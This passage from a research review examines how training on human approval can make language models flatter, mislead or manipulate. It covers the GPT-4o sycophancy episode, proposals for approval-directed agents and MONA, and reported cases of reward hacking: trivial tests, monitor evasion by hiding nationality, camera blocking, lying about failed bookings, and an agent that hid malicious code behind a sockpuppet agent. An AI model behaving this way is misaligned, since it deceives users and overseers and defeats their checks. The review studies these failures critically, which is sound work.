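In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Most of the progress since then seems to have been in understanding why it is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about AIs that do as well as possible on their training objective under every change of conditions.

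If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every such AI will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest AI and one that imitates the evaluator both score perfectly in training. A training method that doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another may then produce the imitator. For example, an engineer might label a set of programs correctly and still miss subtle bugs in harder ones. An AI trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it.

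The theorems prove less than the title suggests. For perfect feedback, they show only that training can go wrong, not how likely this is. This result does not rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings, or that favour honest answers for reasons other than performance. The proofs also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues noted that an advanced AI's concepts may not match human ones. The proofs do not address this difficulty, so the real problem could be harder.

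*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models' internal states can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. The paper's method tries to bring out such knowledge through the prompt. During training, the prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. In use, it describes a better evaluator than any used in training. If the model has learned how rewarded answers vary with the evaluator, it might then give the answers that the better evaluator would reward.

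They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to decide whether a user's one-digit sum was right. The training reward for wrongly agreeing depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. The false-positive rate was 47.9% after ordinary training, 21.6% with correct descriptions of the evaluator, and 47.6% when the descriptions were shuffled so that they no longer matched. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three hardly improved.

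In another test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing. Their method raised the model's even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it had scored before any of this training. The researchers also knew exactly how their evaluators were flawed because they had designed the flaws, and developers rarely have that knowledge.

### Rating after the consequences

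For some tasks, evaluators can wait to judge until they know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one product or none. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

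In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation when it ends, while their opinion still depends on what the chatbot has told them to expect. In hindsight simulation, the customer gives the rating after a language model has simulated the outcome of the purchase. The model simulates this outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to play the customers and simulate the outcomes, and collected 10,000 comparisons for training on each task.

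One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true score fell to −0.71. For instance, it claimed that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true score of 0.18. When the much smaller chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the true score was still 0.12.

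They then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot trained in one of these two ways. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
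| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings given before the outcome would have thought the chatbots equally good. The result is good evidence for collecting ratings after the outcome when the important facts come out soon after the decision. It is weaker evidence for other tasks, because a shop's product table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and the facts in other tasks may be harder to check.

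Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so this kind of hindsight would not reveal that a chatbot had talked someone out of a suitable product. Consequences can also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as the evaluator sees further ahead, but the convergence can be slow. If each step matters 1% less than the one before, about 36% of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 steps. They also concede that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages.

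Hindsight does not solve the SmartVault problem either, because evaluators still have to judge the consequences from what they observe. A good enough fake diamond will still look real a year later. Waiting for real consequences instead of simulated ones also gives a capable agent a reason to control what evaluators see later. Rating an action before the agent takes it removes that reason, but evaluators then have to go back to predicting the outcome.

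## What happened when models were trained on people's approval

Gao and colleagues used a model as the evaluator, so their experiments could not show whether optimisation produces answers that fool people. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with paid human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Other researchers often cite the paper as an example of models learning to mislead people without anyone intending it.

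### People with a few minutes to judge

Wen and colleagues trained two models of 7 billion parameters. One received a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems it was given.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one had learned from human judgements of such arguments, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

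After the training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged the answers the models gave before and after training to 250 questions or problems, without knowing which were which.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
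|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their answers, including many more of the wrong ones. The evaluators don't seem to have become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 for those written before). When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

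### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment, but when they reran the code, the trained model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they explain that the code had cut each passage to less than a tenth of its typical length before the model received it. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86–88% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, which left little to learn except how to sound convincing.

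Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their rerun of the original code, so the missing text can't fully explain that decline.

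A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that developers with less computing power than the leading laboratories commonly cut long inputs. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This second point is reasonable, because evaluators often can't check everything. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

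The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from two easy tests, not from people's ratings.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study. The critics reran the training for only one of its three set-ups and recruited no evaluators. The original measurements are still good evidence that people become worse at judging a model after it has learned to satisfy a weak reward, but they are much weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

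### A chatbot that singles out vulnerable users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback is riskier than training on paid raters' judgements. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model could do with that information.

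Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked about politics and rewarded agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree with even extreme views.

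The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Text at the start of each conversation described the user's character and portrayed the first group as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It also did so in a version where the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. The sensible feedback from the other 98% of users didn't stop this because the chatbot could get high ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

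This kind of failure is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The chatbot trained with that share of vulnerable users also scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

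The study used only simulated users, and the researchers had written the weaknesses into them. It therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists, but not how many real people would reward such behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

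The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

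The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had realised that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

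This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, and it shows that user tests can share the weakness of the training signal, since both measured whether users liked the answers. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes research in this area as mostly observational and often unable to establish whether the reward or the training algorithm is responsible.

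### Whether people rate flattery more highly

Several experiments have since tested the assumption behind OpenAI's explanation, that people give better ratings to answers that side with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where members of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

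Participants rated replies that took their side about 9–15% higher in quality, and in the two studies that report percentages they were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. Those who chatted with the flattering model judged themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They probably would not approve of such advice on reflection, though nobody can check who was right in a real conflict. The study compared only approval with disapproval, because participants often took neutral replies as mild support.

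In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), Naveed and Fain tested one model with four different prompts. One prompt instructed it to put accuracy first, two instructed it to be flattering to different degrees, and the baseline added no instructions, leaving an ordinary chatbot for comparison. They first measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it out of 5.

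| | Accuracy-first version | Baseline | Most flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Average satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 | Not significantly different from baseline |
| Average trust | 3.73 | 4.26 | Not significantly different from baseline |

People liked the most accurate version least, but extra flattery did not raise ratings above the baseline's. The baseline was already quite sycophantic and agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of questions in three standard tests. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the flattery became strong. In most conditions, participants did not find the most flattering replies warmer.

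People seem to prefer some agreement, but probably not unlimited agreement, which may be why the GPT-4o update drew objections so quickly. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. Their accuracy-first version may also have seemed blunt, and they can't separate the effect of bluntness from the effect of more disagreement. But in one study, Cheng and colleagues varied a reply's tone separately from its content. Participants' ratings of quality depended on whether the reply took their side, and a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect.

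### Models trained to be warm

Developers also deliberately train chatbots to be friendly, and this can reduce accuracy even if the training involves no ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

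On factual and medical questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and it was also larger when they stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the original models or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. They seem to have kept most of their knowledge while becoming less likely to give answers the user might not want to hear.

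This is only indirect evidence about training on approval. It shows what can happen if a developer makes a model friendlier, but not that people's ratings make models friendlier. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this as one possibility, along with the idea that warmth and honesty already conflict in the human conversations models learn from.

### Whether evaluators like the flaw, miss it or believe it

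An evaluator can approve a bad answer because they like what is wrong with it, such as flattery, because they don't notice the flaw, or because the answer convinces them of something false. More time and better tools should help an evaluator who misses flaws. They help less if the answer is persuasive and the evaluator has nothing independent to check it against, and they may not help at all if the evaluator sees the flattery and enjoys it.

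The best evidence that people like sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In one of its experiments, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the flattering one. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so many of them seem to have known that they weren't choosing it for its advice.

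The programming experiment mainly supports the second explanation. Wrong programs produced after training could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas those produced before training typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on the tests.

Persuasion seems to have played a part in the question-answering experiment. Evaluators chose between two answers, and those who read arguments from the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time. Lack of information alone would not normally make people do worse than the 50% expected by chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence than the original model, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The shopping chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings also persuaded people with false claims.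 Customers' immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases met their needs, but their immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings clearly did.

The explanations can overlap. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These participants liked being told they were right, but they also seem to have missed the model's bias in their favour, and they became more convinced of their own case. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's remark that users sometimes favour agreeable answers suggests that users liked the agreement, while OpenAI's own testing failed to detect the flaw. The experiments by Williams and colleagues can't show which explanation is most common, because the researchers decided in advance how their simulated users would react.

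### Christiano and Hinton in November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, now thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, reports on lectures that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in Toronto in November 2026. Both regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well, not for wanting to help people. Hinton said that getting a model to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

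His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

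This is much more serious than flattery, and shows that a recent model can deceive a person deliberately and over several steps. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the task, not the person rating the agent's work, and the report doesn't include an explanation of what in the agent's training led to the behaviour. The studies of ratings support Hinton's distinction between pleasing people and having the intended goals. They provide little evidence for or against Christiano's forecast, which also depends on how capable AI systems become and what they end up pursuing.

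### Where human feedback has helped

Human feedback has also made models more useful and more honest. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks that relied only on a supplied text, such as summarising, the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

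People's preferences could in principle share the weaknesses of the ratings used in training. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers. Their reward model had learned from people's general preferences between chatbots, and training against it still raised accuracy by 23 percentage points once both models could read the passage.

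## Rating proposed actions instead of outcomes

An agent that collects ratings over a long task has a reason to influence its later ratings. In 2014 Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which doesn't have this reason. Before each step, it estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if they considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings.

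Suppose an agent, Arthur, has ten tasks to do, one a day, and Hugh rates each day's work from 0 to 1. Honest work gets 0.7. Arthur could instead spend the first day altering the rating form so that every later rating comes out as 1. Hugh would rate that alteration at 0. If Arthur plans for the highest total, it will alter the form, because that gets 9 points and honest work gets 7. If Arthur is approval-directed, it compares only the ratings of the actions available on the first day, 0.7 for honest work and 0 for altering the form, so it does the work.

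### What Hugh has to know

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that rating actions requires much less of a person than rating outcomes. Someone who judges a whole future, as Armstrong's inspector does, may have to understand a world as strange to them as ours would have been to the first farmers. Hugh can judge Arthur's next action knowing only what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence suggests it is in box A. If Hugh has the same evidence and thinks about it for at least as long, he will rate opening box A higher, and Arthur can predict this without either of them having to know where the diamond is.

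Christiano also expects such an agent to accept correction. If Hugh firmly tells Arthur to switch off, Hugh will normally rate switching off highest, so Arthur will do it even if it calculates that staying on would be better. Christiano thinks mistakes will tend to be mild, too. For example, if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur should be half-hearted rather than hostile. That seems right for random carelessness, but if Hugh consistently overrated certain actions, Arthur would still favour them.

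Raters may also find it hard to know everything Arthur knows. In the SmartVault example, people could rate a plan properly only if they could extract what the predictor had inferred about the diamond.

The main drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Arthur would miss the winning queen sacrifice, for example, if Hugh took it for a blunder. If Arthur could predict Hugh perfectly, it would do what Hugh would have told it to. Arthur could still be useful, because it may be much cheaper and faster than Hugh, and Hugh may recognise a good action that he would never have thought of.

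### The bridge

How Hugh assigns ratings also affects what Arthur does. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to avoid a detour.

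Hugh can prevent this by using ratings between 0 and 1. If he gives 0.995 to an unnecessary detour and 0 to a collapse, the detour has an expected rating of just over 0.995, which is higher than that of crossing. He could also judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and mark down the gamble even when the bridge would have held.

### Demski's analogy

Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares approval-directed agents with an earlier solution to a similar problem, known as wireheading. An ordinary reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to increase it, so it has a reason to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. The earlier solution is to have the agent judge each plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite the function so that it always outputs a huge number then scores badly, because the current function assigns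 no value to being rewritten.

A harder problem remains if the present function scores plans by how much a person will like the results, because the agent can raise the score by manipulating the person. Approval-directed agents apply the earlier approach to the person, choosing actions by the person's present judgement of them rather than by how much the person will like the results.

| Plan | Score from the evaluator after the plan | Score from the evaluator now |
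|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the utility function | High | Low |
| Brainwash Hugh | High | Low |

Demski leaves open how developers can trust a learned model of Hugh's judgement and how the agent can compete with agents that plan ahead. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains why both problems are hard in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. A powerful AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to judge them, and it may be wrong about what he would say. The imitation also knows only what Hugh knows. If the AI is inventing new technology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), Hugh has no idea whether that is a good plan.

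The analogy is also imperfect because Hugh has to take in a description of the plan, which could change his mind before he rates it. A utility function is code, and scoring a plan doesn't change it.

### Descriptions that mislead

One critic of Christiano's proposal imagined a computer that could simulate Hugh in a sealed room. For each action Arthur could take, a fresh copy of Hugh reads a detailed description of it and turns a dial to show how much he approves. The critic expected this search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up, which is a small-scale version of Armstrong's marketing worlds.

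Christiano replied that the search would find such a sequence only if Hugh rated whole sequences. If he rates one action at a time, the search can exploit only what fits into the description of a single action. Christiano added that the damage would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out. This second point is less reassuring, because if an action wins by having a description that overpowers Hugh, its rating doesn't reflect what the action does, and the action could still be harmful.

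He would also like Hugh to be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, perhaps with help from AI assistants or from copies of himself, as in the idealised scheme called HCH. But he conceded that even a weak process will produce actions that Hugh misjudges if the search goes on long enough. A smarter Hugh therefore allows a longer search, but not an unlimited one.

Christiano's most ambitious reply is that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Arthur would make a calculation because Hugh would approve of making it, not because it helps him find highly rated actions. Hugh would not approve of searching for mistakes in his own judgement, so Arthur would not search for them. The critic objected that this only moves Hugh's errors from actions to calculations, which he can misjudge just as easily. Christiano has said that internal approval isn't really relevant to AI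 built with methods like today's, in which training shapes the whole system at once and nobody chooses its internal steps.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts much of the objection for systems that learn from real ratings. They have a reason to manipulate Hugh only when they show him an action, not when they carry it out. But he expects optimisation to produce actions that distort a person's judgement merely by being seen, and notes that some researchers think this rules the approach out. Hugh would also have to actually do the reflecting, and in a fairly short time, perhaps a week of working with AI assistants. Christiano considers it an open question whether that would leave Hugh well enough informed.

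### Pride in being honest

Christiano hoped to build approval-directed agents through iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, an AI learns to imitate a person working with copies of the AI, and the cycle repeats with the improved version. Byrnes doubts that IDA can produce very powerful AI, but thinks approval-direction may still be viable without it, because he sees something similar already happening in people.

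Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Alex could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest, and the real Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked. But as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh's reaction to it, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan feels bad to Alex now, which counts against it even if he is sure it would succeed. The imagined Hugh plays the same role as the present human in Demski's analogy. Byrnes attributes the feeling to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothetical part of the brain's innate reward system.

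This is good evidence that an intelligent mind can work this way, at least sometimes. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex may still go through with the trick if other motives outweigh his pride.

A commenter objects that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. Byrnes replies that he has no plan for aligning AI and is studying a human case to learn how such motives work, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without copying them. He adds that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident the people they care about most will despise them for it.

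Byrnes's reply explains why the example interests him, but it doesn't answer the objection. It may even strengthen the objection, because someone who holds to an imagined standard when everyone they know disagrees will also be hard to correct when the standard is wrong. Byrnes notes that the admired person could be a cartoon character, and that what matters is what Alex believes Hugh values, which is Demski's first problem again. The example doesn't help with the second problem either, because although an imagined Hugh can disapprove of lying to a colleague, he can't tell a physicist whether a new theory is any good.

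### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned approval-direction into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with far-sighted ratings, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards at any later point in the task. In state $s_i$ it favours the action

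$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

MONA removes the sum over later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in its place:

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. To train a language model this way, the researchers let it complete a multi-step task, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then update the model as usual. In the rating form example, the nine perfect ratings that follow the tampering would not count towards the reward for the tampering.

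The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. But it has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, so the objection about misleading descriptions still applies.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks designed to encourage an agent to cheat over several steps. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these tasks, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

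In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI grader scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

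In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it, so the penalty can't have caused the hiding.

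The last task allows a trick like the robot hand's. On a small grid, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the researchers' published data that an agent given ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated and did what the researchers wanted 99.9% of the time. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the training removed the cheating.

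These results clearly show that cutting the link to later rewards can remove a strategy that depends on them, but they are weaker evidence about how well MONA would work with a flawed overseer. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of the researchers, the interviewer, Filan, points out that easy tests are as correct as thorough ones, so MONA gives the model no obvious reason to avoid them. Lindner answers that the AI grader probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, although nobody had asked it to prefer them. The researchers did not try rewarding correctness alone.

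In the camera task, the approval came from a program with the right behaviour already built in. The researchers added random noise to the approval and could still find settings that avoided cheating. But human raters have many systematic biases, and Lindner accepts that such bias could do more damage than random noise, a fairly benign kind of error.

### What the approval may depend on

The overseer has to rate a step by how good it seems, without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the rating depends on the outcome instead. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to put nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think hindsight ratings, which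 Liang and colleagues used for shopping chatbots, will be riskier for very capable agents.

Rating actions by their predicted outcomes can cause the same problem as rating them by their actual outcomes. Filan raises an objection from Richard Ngo, who in 2020 imagined an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, correctly predicts that the finished book will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will sell well as propaganda for AI. Filan concludes that MONA is safe unless the overseer can foresee the good result but not what is wrong with how it comes about. Lindner agrees and says this could happen with prediction markets, but thinks training is unlikely to find such plans when a person does the forecasting.

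MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and only a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this. Lindner describes ordinary RLHF for chatbots as more or less MONA already, because people usually rate one reply at a time. MONA would therefore not remove the flattery and misleading arguments that such ratings encourage. He advises making each step as large as possible, provided that the agent can't do irreversible harm within one.

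### The cost in performance

In their own account of MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say it will often produce an agent that looks worse than one trained in the ordinary way. This is almost true by definition, because ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA doesn't. If the reward is accurate, the agent trained with MONA really is worse.

Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it beforehand, so it would have been very hard to teach with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates this limitation. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it after some thought. He thinks some openings that Go programs have discovered are better examples,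 because people see their point only after about ten more moves.

An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from there on, the trained agent will earn at least as much as the expert. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. Filan suggests training a Go program on the approval of another program that plays like a strong amateur, and measuring how far the trained program surpasses the amateur one. I would find that more informative than the three tasks in the paper. The researchers chose those tasks because their rewards were faulty, so the results could not show what MONA loses when the reward is good.

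In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on current systems, which they thought were weak enough for developers to notice cheating and correct it. That advice may not last, because the agent that posted malicious code on GitHub and created a second agent to vouch for it was already deceiving someone over several steps.

Heath tested a more realistic overseer on the camera task by replacing the ideal approval with a learned one. One simple model predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the researchers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the results come from single runs. As Heath points out,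 an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so it's unclear from this run whether the learned approval prevented cheating or was just too weak to teach the agent anything.

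## Whether an AI should aim at an evaluation at all

Approval-directed agents still aim at a rating, though only for one action at a time. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that developers should give up every design in which an agent's goal is a high evaluation, including approval-directed agents whose actions can be as rich as a few paragraphs of English. In his view, the goal itself causes the problem, so a better evaluator won't fix it.

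### What makes an agent a grader-optimiser

Turner considers systems with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The actor is a grader-optimiser if the grader's output is the main or only thing it tries to increase. If $G(p)$ is the grade of plan $p$, the agent is looking for

$$\arg\max_p\, G(p)$$

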